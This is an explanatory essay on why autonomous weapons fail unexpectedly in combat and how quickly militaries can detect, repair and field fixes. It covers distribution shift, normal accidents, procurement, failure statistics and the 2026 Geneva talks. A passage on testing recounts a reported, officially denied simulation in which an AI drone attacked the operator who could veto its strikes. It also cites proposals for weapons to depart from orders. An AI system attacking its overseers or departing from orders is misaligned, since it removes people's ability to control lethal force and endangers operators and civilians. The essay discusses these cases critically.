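# Unforeseen failures of autonomous weapons in combat, and whether militaries can fix them during a war

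## What autonomous weapons are and why their failures are hard to predict

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have relied on a few such weapons for decades, mainly guns and missiles that shoot down incoming fire faster than a crew could react. They test these weapons before use, but tests cannot reproduce every place, enemy and use that a war will bring, so a weapon that passed its tests can still fail in combat. Some people expect militaries to find such faults beforehand or correct them during the war. Others argue that the first failures may happen too fast, do too much harm or go unnoticed.

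Both camps want to avoid what American military policy calls an "unintended engagement", an attack on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The victims may be civilians or, in cases of friendly fire, the operators' own or allied forces. During a tense standoff, an unintended engagement could also start a fight that nobody had ordered.

### Who chooses the target

Governments have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A common starting point is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It categorizes weapons by what the human operator does rather than how sophisticated the machine is.

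A semi-autonomous weapon needs a person to approve each attack. The American HARM, a missile that homes in on radar transmissions, is semi-autonomous even though nobody steers it after launch. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016) gives its flight time as about four and a half minutes, and its seeker covers a small area. To use it well, a crew has to fire it at a radar whose position they know or can guess, so they are choosing the target. The classification depends on how the weapon is used as well as on its hardware. The Department of Defense counts such "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if they rely on procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it turns on.

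A supervised autonomous weapon attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. One example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry against incoming missiles. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that most existing weapons able to find and attack targets by themselves were defensive systems under human supervision. Their users meant them to fire on their own only when people had no time to respond.

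Harpy, an Israeli munition, has no such supervisor. It circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours, searching for radar signals, and dives into the radar it finds. The people who launch it know roughly where enemy radars may be, but they do not pick the one it will hit. US policy treats supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon. In popular shorthand, the human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one and "out of the loop" of a weapon like Harpy.

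Software that only ranks buildings or people as possible targets, and leaves the attack to someone else, is none of these. It is not a weapon, and the Department of Defense's directive excludes systems that are not weapons. If engineers build the same function into a weapon, so that it points out targets to a gunner, the weapon is semi-autonomous. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues instead for treating the software "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to a strike, as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds no need for wholesale change, but complains that people routinely confuse the existing categories. The directive's wording may change anyway, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the secretary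 of war 90 days to update it.

### Predictable, up to an unknown limit

Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, starts from the generous assumption that the weapon does its job lawfully under most conditions, and focuses on the rest. He thinks people misunderstand complex autonomous systems when they call them "unpredictable", as they often do. Such a system may behave predictably and safely nearly all the time, but its makers cannot confirm its behaviour under every condition it could meet, so its operators are unsure where the good behaviour stops.

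A weapon that behaved erratically would probably do so during testing, and the testers would send it back. A weapon with unknown limits performs well in repeated trials, and people come to rely on it until it meets a condition that exceeds those limits and that the trials did not include. Operators who don't know the limits can't deliberately keep the weapon within them, so they can control it only by intervening after something has gone wrong.

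More sophisticated systems can handle more situations, but their limits are harder to find. An old mechanical thermostat does so little that its owner can predict everything it will do. Nobody can list in advance every moment when a self-driving car should brake or turn in a crowded street, so the car has to decide for itself, and nobody can say exactly what it will do each time. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules, are harder still to predict, because even their designers often cannot tell why a network gave a particular answer. Scharre describes an experiment by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune with networks that generally identified objects as well as people do. But the same networks also identified images that looked to humans like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. No person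 would make these mistakes, so it is hard for people to guess what the next ones will be.

### Where the surprises come from

The Department of Defense lists causes of failure including coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Most of these causes fall into five groups. Some of the clearest examples come from aviation and industry.

Software bugs are the most obvious source of failure. Scharre cites figures showing that programmers leave on average 15 to 50 errors in every thousand lines of code, and that rigorous testing has in some cases cut the rate to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code. Even at the lower rates, that would leave between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, though most may never matter. NASA eliminated the errors in the space shuttle's code, but that code had only about 500,000 lines,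 and Scharre judges the same effort infeasible for programs with many millions of lines.

Parts that work as designed, or fail in small ways, can also interact in ways nobody planned for. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a necessary valve closed, and a repair tag on the control panel hid its indicator light. Then a pressure-release valve opened as designed but stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took thirteen seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve, and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the accident as a leading example for his theory of "normal accidents", which holds that such failures are eventually inevitable in certain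 complex systems. Engineers cannot test every combination in advance, because even thirty components with two states each can be combined in more than a billion ways.

An unfamiliar environment can expose a fault that did not appear at home. Don Sheppard, a retired air force major general, said on CNN in February 2007 that all the onboard computer systems on eight American F-22 fighters shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. He said the air force came close to losing the aircraft. The testers knew about the date line but had missed how the software would respond to crossing it. An F-22 is not an autonomous weapon, but having pilots on board did not reveal the fault any earlier.

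Some environments hold many more such traps than others. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that automatic target recognition deteriorates quickly in more cluttered scenes and worse weather. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) contrasts the open sky, where little can confuse a sensor, with a street in a city at war, where a figure in an upstairs window could be hanging laundry or preparing to fire. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, is arguing for keeping people in lethal decisions, but the contrast holds whether or not one accepts that conclusion.

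In war, an enemy also looks for faults on purpose. He may break into the software, and Scharre cites two hackers who showed in 2015 that they could remotely take over the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road. He may also feed false data to the sensors, which engineers call spoofing, or exploit something the weapon reliably does, which requires no access to the weapon. For example, a cheap transmitter in the wrong place might be enough to misdirect a munition that dives at radar signals. Deception depends less on chance than the other sources of failure, because an opponent who learns that a rare condition works against the weapon can create that condition every day.

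Finally, operators may misunderstand a machine that is still working. On 1 June 2009 the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 froze over the Atlantic, a rare but not serious fault, and the autopilot disengaged, returning control to the pilots. Within eleven seconds they had correctly identified the problem, and the aircraft was still flying normally. The pilots then misread one instrument after another and stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre blames the crash in part on poor displays and on automation whose workings the crew could not see.

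### Distribution shift

Several of these surprises have a structure that researchers in machine learning call distribution shift: a difference between the conditions on which engineers built and tested a system and those it meets in use. Let x stand for what the sensors record and y for the correct label, such as "tank" or "bus". The distribution P(x, y) gives how often each pairing of input and label turns up. A shift exists whenever the distribution in training differs from the one in deployment:

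P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y)

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, separate several ways in which this can happen.

The inputs may change while the correct label for any given input stays the same. This is called covariate shift, in which p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. The standard example is a camera system trained on daytime images and then used at night. Heavier rain than the designers allowed for and a lens that has begun to blur have the same effect.

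The frequency of each kind of object, p(y), can change while the appearance of each kind, p(x|y), stays the same. This is called label shift. Suppose a recogniser correctly flags 95 per cent of military trucks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones. In a test with equal numbers of both, 95 of every 100 flags are right. It is then used on a road where one truck in twenty is military. Among a thousand trucks, it will flag about 47 of the 50 military ones and about 47 of the 950 civilian ones. Half of its flags are now wrong, although its error rate for each kind of truck has not changed. A frequency can also rise from zero, when a type of vehicle appears that was not in the training data.

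Concept shift occurs when the meaning of the inputs, p(y|x), changes while their distribution, p(x), stays the same. For example, a captured tank looks the same after it has changed sides. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a white paper that calls for regulating the algorithms behind such weapons, Colijn and Podar (2025) write that new uniforms or new legal definitions could disrupt the recognition of combatants. They add that a long war changes the environment in which a system learned. A weapon that works well in the first month of a war may therefore work badly in the twelfth, even if the weapon itself hasn't changed.

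Engineers define an "operational design domain", the range of conditions for which they vouch for a system's safety. Hodge and colleagues show that training can leave gaps inside this domain as well as outside it. For a car that reads European traffic signs, a Chinese sign lies outside the domain. A rare European sign lies inside, but the car may misread it because the training images included too few examples, and it may misread another because the training process failed to pick that sign up. Keeping a system within its approved conditions therefore does not guarantee that it has learned to handle what it will meet there.

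### Damage potential and shared faults

How much a failure matters depends on how much damage the weapon can do before someone stops it, which Scharre calls its damage potential. This increases with the weapon's inherent hazard (the size of its warhead and the kind of target it attacks), its rate of attack, ammunition and range, and the time between the start of the failure and its correction. The number of wrong attacks one weapon can make is roughly limited by its ammunition or by its rate of attack multiplied by the time to correction, whichever is lower.

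Scharre illustrates this with radar-hunting weapons that could all use the same seeker. Suppose the seeker mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. A faulty HARM can hit one wrong object, and only if that object is in view during a flight of a few minutes. After that the crew can stop firing. A faulty Harpy can also hit only one, but it has hours and a wide area in which to come across it, and the operators may be unable to call back others already in the air. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles and 8 to 24 hours of endurance could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles. If the same drone needed a controller's approval before each shot, the controller could halt it after the first mistake.

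This kind of human control is better at limiting damage than at preventing the first failure, because an operator may not learn that something is wrong until the weapon has already hit the wrong target. If the weapon acts too quickly, the operator may not be able to limit the damage either. Scharre compares the supervisor to a passenger who can grab the wheel of a self-driving car. An attentive passenger makes the car safer at walking pace but has only an illusion of control in dense traffic at highway speed.

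A shared fault is present in every copy of a weapon because all of them run the same software or have the same design, so it can make many weapons fail at once. Suppose each of a hundred weapons has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, the average is one failure a day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is below one in ten million. If a single condition triggers the same fault in all of them, the average is still one failure a day, but all hundred fail on one day in a hundred, on average, and none fail on the other days. The F-22s over the Pacific failed in this second way. Soldiers make mistakes too, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make the same mistake in the same way. He therefore asks militaries to add up the damage that all the weapons of one type in use at a time could do.

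When a fault is shared, someone has to fix, restrict or withdraw every copy of the weapon in use, not just the one that failed. The correction time is how long this takes, counted from the first failure. Identical software helps because one repair can work for every copy, provided that somebody has recognised the fault and the repair reaches the units that are fighting.

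## Can militaries find the faults in time?

The optimistic view is that no army wants a weapon that kills its own soldiers or misses the enemy, so armies will buy weapons that work, test them, and repair any faults the tests missed during the war, as they do with aircraft and missiles. Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, made part of this case on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people debate how to do the most good. He was replying to Elon Musk and more than 100 other experts, who had asked the United Nations in August 2017 to ban autonomous weapons.

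### The optimistic argument, premise by premise

Bogosian expects armed forces to hand a decision to a machine only once they judge it competent. He reasons that machines good enough to replace people in battlefield decisions will probably be at least as good as people at avoiding errors. The machines don't have to be perfect to meet that standard, because human soldiers also shoot the wrong people.

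The record of Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that defends ships, partly supports this premise. Phalanx has killed two people in accidents, but without it ships would need more sailors to man other guns, and some of those sailors would have died. Four American ships carrying Phalanx have had fatal incidents: the Stark (a missile strike in 1987), the Cole (a suicide bombing in 2000), and the Fitzgerald and the John S. McCain (collisions in 2017). These incidents killed 71 of roughly a thousand crew. Replacing the four ships' nine Phalanx guns with eighteen manual guns, each manned by two sailors, would have put 36 more people on board. At the same death rate, two or three of them would have died (36 × 71/1,000 ≈ 2.6).

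The estimate slightly favours Phalanx over manual guns, but one more fatal accident would reverse the result. It assumes that two manual guns would replace each Phalanx and that their crews would have died at the same rate as everyone else on board. It leaves out accidents with the manual guns and attacks they would have failed to stop, and counting these would favour Phalanx further. But Phalanx fires at fast objects heading for a ship, usually with few civilians nearby, so its record is weak evidence about a drone that searches for trucks in a town.

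An army also has to judge a weapon's competence before using it in combat, and it may buy a weapon it knows is flawed. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of how software contributes to military accidents, gives examples from Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, ran user tests on an early Patriot control panel. He recalled that an insect could change the settings by landing on it. He said the army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money. Government auditors found that the army had also gone ahead with production in earlier rounds of Patriot's development, although tests had identified major problems.

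Supporters extend this argument to civilians. They say no army will adopt a weapon that can't tell its own side's uniforms from the enemy's, because it will kill the army's own troops. A weapon that can make that distinction, they argue, can also tell enemy uniforms from civilian clothes.

Recognising friendly troops is a different task from recognising who may lawfully be attacked, because friendly troops can help the weapon by wearing agreed markings, carrying transponders and reporting where they are. A commander can also protect them without relying on recognition, by letting the weapon attack only beyond a certain line on the map, but this does not protect civilians beyond that line. Clothing does not settle who may lawfully be attacked, since a soldier who surrenders is still in uniform but may no longer be attacked. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026),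 a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says that people's status and protection can change rapidly before a strike.

Objects raise the same difficulty. A warship is a military objective by its nature, but a house becomes one only because of how people use it or intend to use it. Autonomous weapons strike when their sensors match a general "target profile", such as a vehicle's shape or heat signature. The ICRC considers such profiles poorly suited to cues that depend so much on context. Even the easier task of identifying objects that are military by nature can go wrong, as when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

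The next premise is that testing exposes the faults. Wood (2023) wrote *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* in response to a news story that a simulated American drone had attacked its own operator, who could veto its strikes. The air force denied having run any such simulation, and the colonel who had told the story called it a thought experiment. Wood, who studies the ethics of war, argues that even if the story had been true, the simulation would have served its purpose, because engineers could then have removed the behaviour or scrapped the design before anyone used it. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy calls for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and this drone would have failed the review.

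Wood also warns against punishing developers for every failure. He argues that this pressure will make teams reveal fewer errors without making them better engineers. He imagines that the F-22's manufacturer had known about the date-line fault in advance. If it feared a scandal, it could have kept the aircraft away from the date line until a war required them to cross it.

Militaries have good reason to reward people who report faults, but people can report only the faults they find. A fault that appears once in several thousand attacks will probably not appear in a few hundred trials. Testers may also have trouble deciding what counts as a fault. Wood cites two US Army War College authors who want autonomous weapons to find their own ways of fighting, and even to depart from their orders to serve a greater aim. Engineers would have to allow these new methods while ruling out unlawful ones,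 including some that nobody has thought of yet. Wood accepts that "testing is never really complete", because adversaries will keep looking for ways to undermine a weapon.

The remaining option is to repair weapons during the war. Engineers fixed the F-22s quickly after they got home, but the cause of that failure, the date line, did not change while they worked. An enemy can adapt to a repair. If a new version of a recogniser ignores his decoys, he can change their shape. Both sides are learning, so an army can succeed only by correcting its weapons faster than the enemy finds new tricks. Some forces do correct theirs quickly, as the drone units in Ukraine have shown.

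### Normal accidents

All four premises depend on the idea that people can find and remove faults one by one. According to Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which he illustrated with the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, this isn't true of systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts interact in ways the operators can't easily follow, and tightly coupled if one event leads so quickly to the next that people have little time to step in.

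Each property calls for a different kind of organisation. In a tightly coupled system, a small mishap can grow into a disaster within moments, so someone at the centre must be able to give orders that everyone follows at once. In a complex system, the people on the spot understand the problem best, so they need freedom to improvise. An organisation can't fully do both, so, according to the theory, accidents are unavoidable. Ding cites a false alarm in 1979, when American warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack and the United States began preparing to retaliate. Someone had loaded data from a training tape just as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station.

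An autonomous weapon that picks a target and fires within seconds is tightly coupled by design, and one that runs on millions of lines of code is complex. If Perrow is right, repairing such a weapon after an accident removes one way it can fail disastrously but leaves many others. The repair may also create new ones, since it usually adds code that interacts with the rest.

The usual reply comes from research on "high reliability organisations", which have run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. The standard examples are the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines. Their crews defer to whoever knows most about a problem, regardless of rank, and study small failures before they become large ones. They cope with Perrow's dilemma by passing authority to the centre or to the people on the spot as the situation requires. Some scholars have proposed this model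 for autonomous weapons. But in many of the military operations behind the research, such as flying aircraft outside combat, safety did not have to compete with other goals, whereas in war it does. A commander under attack may keep using a weapon of doubtful reliability because the alternative looks worse.

Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable also doesn't predict how often they will happen, and a weapon that goes wrong once in fifty years may still be worth having. The theory is a reason to doubt any promise of zero accidents, but it can't show that autonomous weapons would do more harm than the soldiers or older weapons they replace.

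### What buying software has to do with it

Ding thinks both schools start too late, because they study what armed forces do with a system after acquiring it. In one study of military aviation mishaps, 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that mattered for safety came at the concept stage. American military software has typically followed a "waterfall" sequence, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, and ordinary users try it near the end. By then, changing the basic design costs too much. Ding argues that this produces confusing displays, leaves weaknesses undiscovered because developers don't know how soldiers will use the system, and makes it hard to fix even the weaknesses that users report.

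His most detailed case is the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracked aircraft and matched weapons to them. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew mistook it for an Iranian fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. They decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on the radar.

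The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to work it out by comparing altitudes from different moments in their heads, on paper or on a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, had argued in the 1970s for adding an indicator to show this, and remembers shouting at his boss about it. He also recalls that the navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting of a few hours.

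The tests did little to expose the problem. Threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell an attack was about to begin when other aircraft left the range. Government auditors described the limits of the testing in a report published three weeks after the shootdown, but they had finished their interviews in March 1988, before it happened.

The case also offers some support for the rival theories. According to one reconstruction, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would have learned, correctly, that the American aircraft was descending. That looks like one of Perrow's freak interactions, although Ding replies that the developers should have foreseen it and added an alert. The high-reliability school can point to the crew's inexperience with Aegis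 under stress. According to *Newsweek*, one officer was so uncomfortable with computers that he used his screen to hold sticky notes. Ding doubts that better training would have been enough.

Ding made his task harder by choosing accidents that other scholars use to illustrate the rival theories. Still, he has only four American cases, each with several overlapping causes, and nobody can test whether a better display would have changed the events of July 1988. His one favourable case is software from Kessel Run, a US Air Force effort that develops programs in short cycles with their users. The air force used the software in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Ding credits this approach with reducing safety risks, but planning an airlift is very different from choosing targets.

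If he is right, militaries can prevent more accidents than Perrow's theory allows by changing how they buy software. They may be slow to change, because established contractors profit from the present system and know how to defend it, and senior procurement officials learned their jobs under it.

### Five steps of a wartime repair

To repair a fault in wartime, someone has to notice it, diagnose it, write a fix, check the fix and distribute it to every weapon in use. The repair takes roughly as long as all five steps combined, so quick programming helps little if nobody notices the fault for a month.

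Faults in autonomous weapons are hard to notice. A crew that chooses its own target can compare the result with what it intended, but the users of an autonomous weapon often can't because, as the ICRC observes, they do not know in advance exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The munition may destroy itself far behind enemy lines without sending back a picture. Friendly troops who are hit can report the mistake by radio or to their commanders, but civilians may have no way to reach the unit responsible, which may not believe them anyway. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, also makes a crew more likely to record a wrong hit as a correct one.

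After noticing a failure, a military still has to find the cause. This is difficult with neural networks, and institutions can make it harder. Ding reports that the military officers who staff accident inquiries tend to avoid blaming senior procurement officials, and so leave the design process unexamined. The 153-page official report on the Vincennes contains more than 70 references to the ship's captain and none to RCA. After the McCain collision in 2017, which killed ten sailors, the navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigators found problems with the navigation software. A military that wrongly blames its operators will retrain them and keep using the faulty system in combat.

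A coding error may take an afternoon to fix. A target-recognition model that has learned the wrong patterns needs retraining on new examples of whatever fooled it, and someone has to collect and label them, perhaps under fire. Other faults come from design decisions so old that changing them would mean rebuilding the system. The people in charge also may not think a known fault is worth fixing. Exercises had shown that the Patriot air defence system had trouble identifying friendly aircraft, for example, but the problem still had no lasting fix when Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

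The fix then needs checking, because it can break something that used to work. A recogniser that engineers have retrained to ignore inflatable tanks may also ignore some real ones. Regression testing, or repeating the earlier tests after a change, is supposed to catch this. But it takes time and equipment, and a unit at the front may prefer to use the fix unchecked rather than wait two weeks.

Finally, the fix has to reach the weapons. Jamming can block a transmission, some units may have older hardware that can't run the new version, and a munition already in the air may be out of reach. Someone also has to treat the delivery as urgent. In the 1991 Gulf War, specialists had already written a patch for a Patriot timing error but had not given it priority when an incoming missile killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran.

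Commanders can withdraw a faulty weapon, or restrict it to places where the fault does no harm, before anyone understands the cause. That ends the wrong attacks almost as soon as someone notices them, but the force has to do without the weapon in the meantime. This is easier when the weapon is one of many types of drone than when it is the only system that can stop incoming missiles.

### Counting the wrong attacks

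A simple formula shows how much the delay matters:

expected wrong attacks = weapons × attacks per weapon per day × error rate × days until correction

Suppose an army has 500 autonomous drones in use and each makes two attacks a day. A fault causes one attack in 500 to hit something it should not, and the army needs ten days to correct it.

500 × 2 × 0.002 × 10 = 20

The army should expect 20 wrong attacks. If correction took 100 days, it should expect 200. Halving the error rate prevents as many wrong attacks as halving the correction time, so in principle a force can make up for weaker testing with faster correction.

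In practice, a rarer error is harder to notice. Suppose the 500 drones belong to 100 units with five each. Each unit then makes ten attacks a day and can expect one wrong attack every 50 days. Over the ten days, about four units in five will see no wrong attacks, and most of the others will see only one, which they may put down to bad luck. The pattern becomes visible only if someone collects reports from all the units.

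By the same formula, the faulty drones can still be a better choice than soldiers. If soldiers made the same 10,000 attacks with an error rate of 0.004, they would hit 40 wrong targets, compared with the drones' 20. Bogosian's comparison with human error is most convincing here, provided that somebody has measured both rates under the same conditions. But the rate in combat is what matters, and an army learns that only by fighting. If unfamiliar terrain raises the drones' error rate from 0.002 to 0.02, they will make 200 wrong attacks instead of 20.

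An average does not show how failures are spread over time. A different fault might have only a 2 per cent chance of appearing during the ten days, but make all 1,000 attacks on a single day go wrong. The expected number is again 20, but cutting the correction time from ten days to one would save nobody, because all the harm would come on the first day. A fault that every copy shares can behave like this, and so can one that an enemy discovers and saves for the right moment.

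The formula also gives every wrong attack equal weight, though hitting an empty truck is less serious than hitting an airliner, or a foreign warship during a standoff. An attack on either of those could start a war, which no later software update would undo. Bogosian expects autonomous weapons to make war less likely in some crises, because a government can accept money for lost machines more easily than for dead soldiers. That argument applies to clashes between unmanned forces, but not to cases where a machine's mistake kills people.

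### Three policies

Some would let the weapons attack but keep a person able to stop them. According to the ICRC, militaries already do this with almost all existing autonomous weapons and use most of them where there are no civilians. As Scharre argues, though, supervision is better at limiting damage than at preventing the first failure, and very fast attacks can make it useless. Requiring a person to approve each shot also has limits, since people decided to fire on Flight 655.

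The ICRC wants supervision too, but considers it insufficient. It asks governments to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, as well as unpredictable ones, whose functioning and effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. For the rest, it would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and allow use only where there are no civilians. Users would also have to be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon. The ICRC has called for ruling out unpredictable weapons since May 2021, according to its *Autonomous weapons*.

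The legal argument starts from the law of war, which requires whoever launches an attack to judge whether it is lawful. A commander who doesn't know what an autonomous weapon will hit must therefore judge every strike it could make, over the whole area and time it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes during that time. He can do that only if strict limits keep the number of possibilities small. Under this rule, an army could not send out a weapon whose faults it expected to discover in use. The ICRC adds that early bans have worked before, citing the protocol against blinding lasers, which governments adopted before armies had used the lasers widely.

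The proposal's effect depends on how strictly "sufficiently" is read. A strict reading would prohibit many complex weapons, because nobody knows exactly which conditions will make them fail, and a lenient one would allow the very weapons that fail unexpectedly. The ICRC's objection to weapons that target people does not depend on how reliable they are, so faster software repairs would not resolve it. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm was an ethical problem that better technology could not fix.

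Others would field the weapons and improve them. Bogosian thinks armed forces are a good place to make AI safer, because machines built to kill will face the strictest demands for reliability. He also doubts that a ban would hold, because arms control seems to work only for weapons that states do not consider vital. Fielding the weapons and then improving them means accepting some wrong attacks and relying on quick corrections. This is easiest to defend for weapons that individually do little damage, work where observers can see the results, and can all be switched off at once.

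Some of the companies that build the most capable AI models do not think the models are ready for this use. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote that such systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not oppose the weapons in principle and said they might prove critical for national defence, but he thought they would need guardrails that did not yet exist. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability. It was demanding that its AI suppliers allow "any lawful use", and it had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems.

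His statement dates from February 2026 and concerns general-purpose models, so it does not cover the narrower software that steers a Harpy towards a radar. In early March, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement with the department that bars anyone from using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* also describes a technical barrier. The models run only in data centres, and the company does not install them on "edge devices", computers in the field that could include those inside a weapon. This refusal is weaker evidence about reliability than Amodei's explicit judgement, because OpenAI may have other reasons for it.

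### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments had a chance to choose between these policies at the seventh review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The convention is a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of arms. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a majority considered the existing laws of war inadequate for automated targeting. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. Russia held that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms and, according to NPR, proposed five years of talks about them.

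The compromise emerged at half past four on the Saturday morning. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes how the text changed overnight in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. According to Løvold, in the draft at about two o'clock the experts were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three the experts were only to "elaborate" an instrument, and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

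The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a significant step after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC (2026), which had wanted binding rules within a year, regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate them. The general laws of war still apply to autonomous weapons, but each government decides how much testing a weapon needs and how quickly its owners must correct it.

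## What testing can establish before use and after a repair

Armed forces usually gather evidence about a new weapon in stages, beginning with cheap, artificial tests and moving on to expensive, realistic ones.

Engineers start with simulation, running the weapon's software against a computer model of terrain, weather and targets. They can simulate thousands of attacks overnight, including some that would be too dangerous to stage. In the laboratory they add real hardware, for example by feeding artificial radar signals into a seeker. On a test range they fly or fire the complete weapon at targets they have set up. In the last stage, operational testing, ordinary soldiers instead of the developers use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage, preferably against people who play the enemy and try to fool it.

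### What a clean record proves

Suppose a weapon attacks the right target in all 30 of its test firings. Its failure rate could be zero, but it could also be quite high. If the weapon fails with probability p on each firing, and the firings are independent, the chance of n firings without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A weapon that fails 2 per cent of the time would therefore get through 30 firings without a failure more often than not. To find out how bad the weapon could plausibly be, statisticians look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

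(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a weapon completes a series of trials without failing, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.) After 30 clean firings the exact limit is 9.5 per cent, so testers cannot rule out a weapon that fails nearly once in every ten attacks. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, it takes about 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure.

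The 95 per cent means that testers who use the method on many weapons will set the limit too low at most one time in 20. It does not mean that a particular weapon has a 95 per cent chance of being under its limit, because that chance also depends on what people knew about the weapon before the tests.

Even a low failure rate leads to failures if a weapon has enough chances to fail. If each attack has a probability p of failure, the chance of at least one failure in N attacks is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. An army whose drones make 1,000 attacks a day at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrong attack each day, and is almost certain to have one within a week. For some weapons, counting attacks understates the chances to fail. An air-defence system can misidentify any aircraft it tracks, and in 2003 Patriot crews had far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles overhead.

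### When the trials don't resemble the war

The 3/n rule describes the mix of conditions in the trials. If some combat attacks happen in a condition that the testers left out, the overall failure rate is

(1 − q) × a + q × b

where q is the share of attacks made in the untested condition, a is the failure rate in tested conditions and b is the failure rate in the untested one. Suppose a weapon has passed 3,000 trials in clear air, so that a is probably below 0.1 per cent. In combat, 5 per cent of its attacks take place in smoke, and one in five of those goes wrong. Smoke alone then adds a full percentage point to the failure rate, ten times the limit that the trials seemed to establish. Another 3,000 trials in clear air would not reveal the problem.

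If testers spread a fixed number of trials over more conditions, each condition gets fewer. Thirty firings divided among ten conditions leave three for each, and three firings without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent. Testers can pool the results only if they have good reason to think the weapon behaves the same way in all ten conditions.

The trials may also be less independent than they look. If a team fires 100 times a day for 30 days, and success depends on something that hardly changes within a day, such as haze, the team has 3,000 firings but has sampled only 30 days' conditions. The weapon could still fail on up to 9.5 per cent of days. Testing more copies of the weapon doesn't help much with a fault they all share.

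An enemy makes the calculation even less reliable. If he learns that smoke confuses the weapon, he can raise q from 5 per cent towards 100.

### Looking for failures on purpose

Trial counts alone could not justify fielding a complex weapon, but engineers can also use their knowledge of how it works to choose tests that are likely to reveal faults. Programmers routinely test software at boundary values, such as midnight, zero or the largest number a counter can hold. In 2007, a fault shut down the computers of F-22s crossing the international date line. Thousands of flights over the continental United States would not have exposed it, but one simulated crossing might well have.

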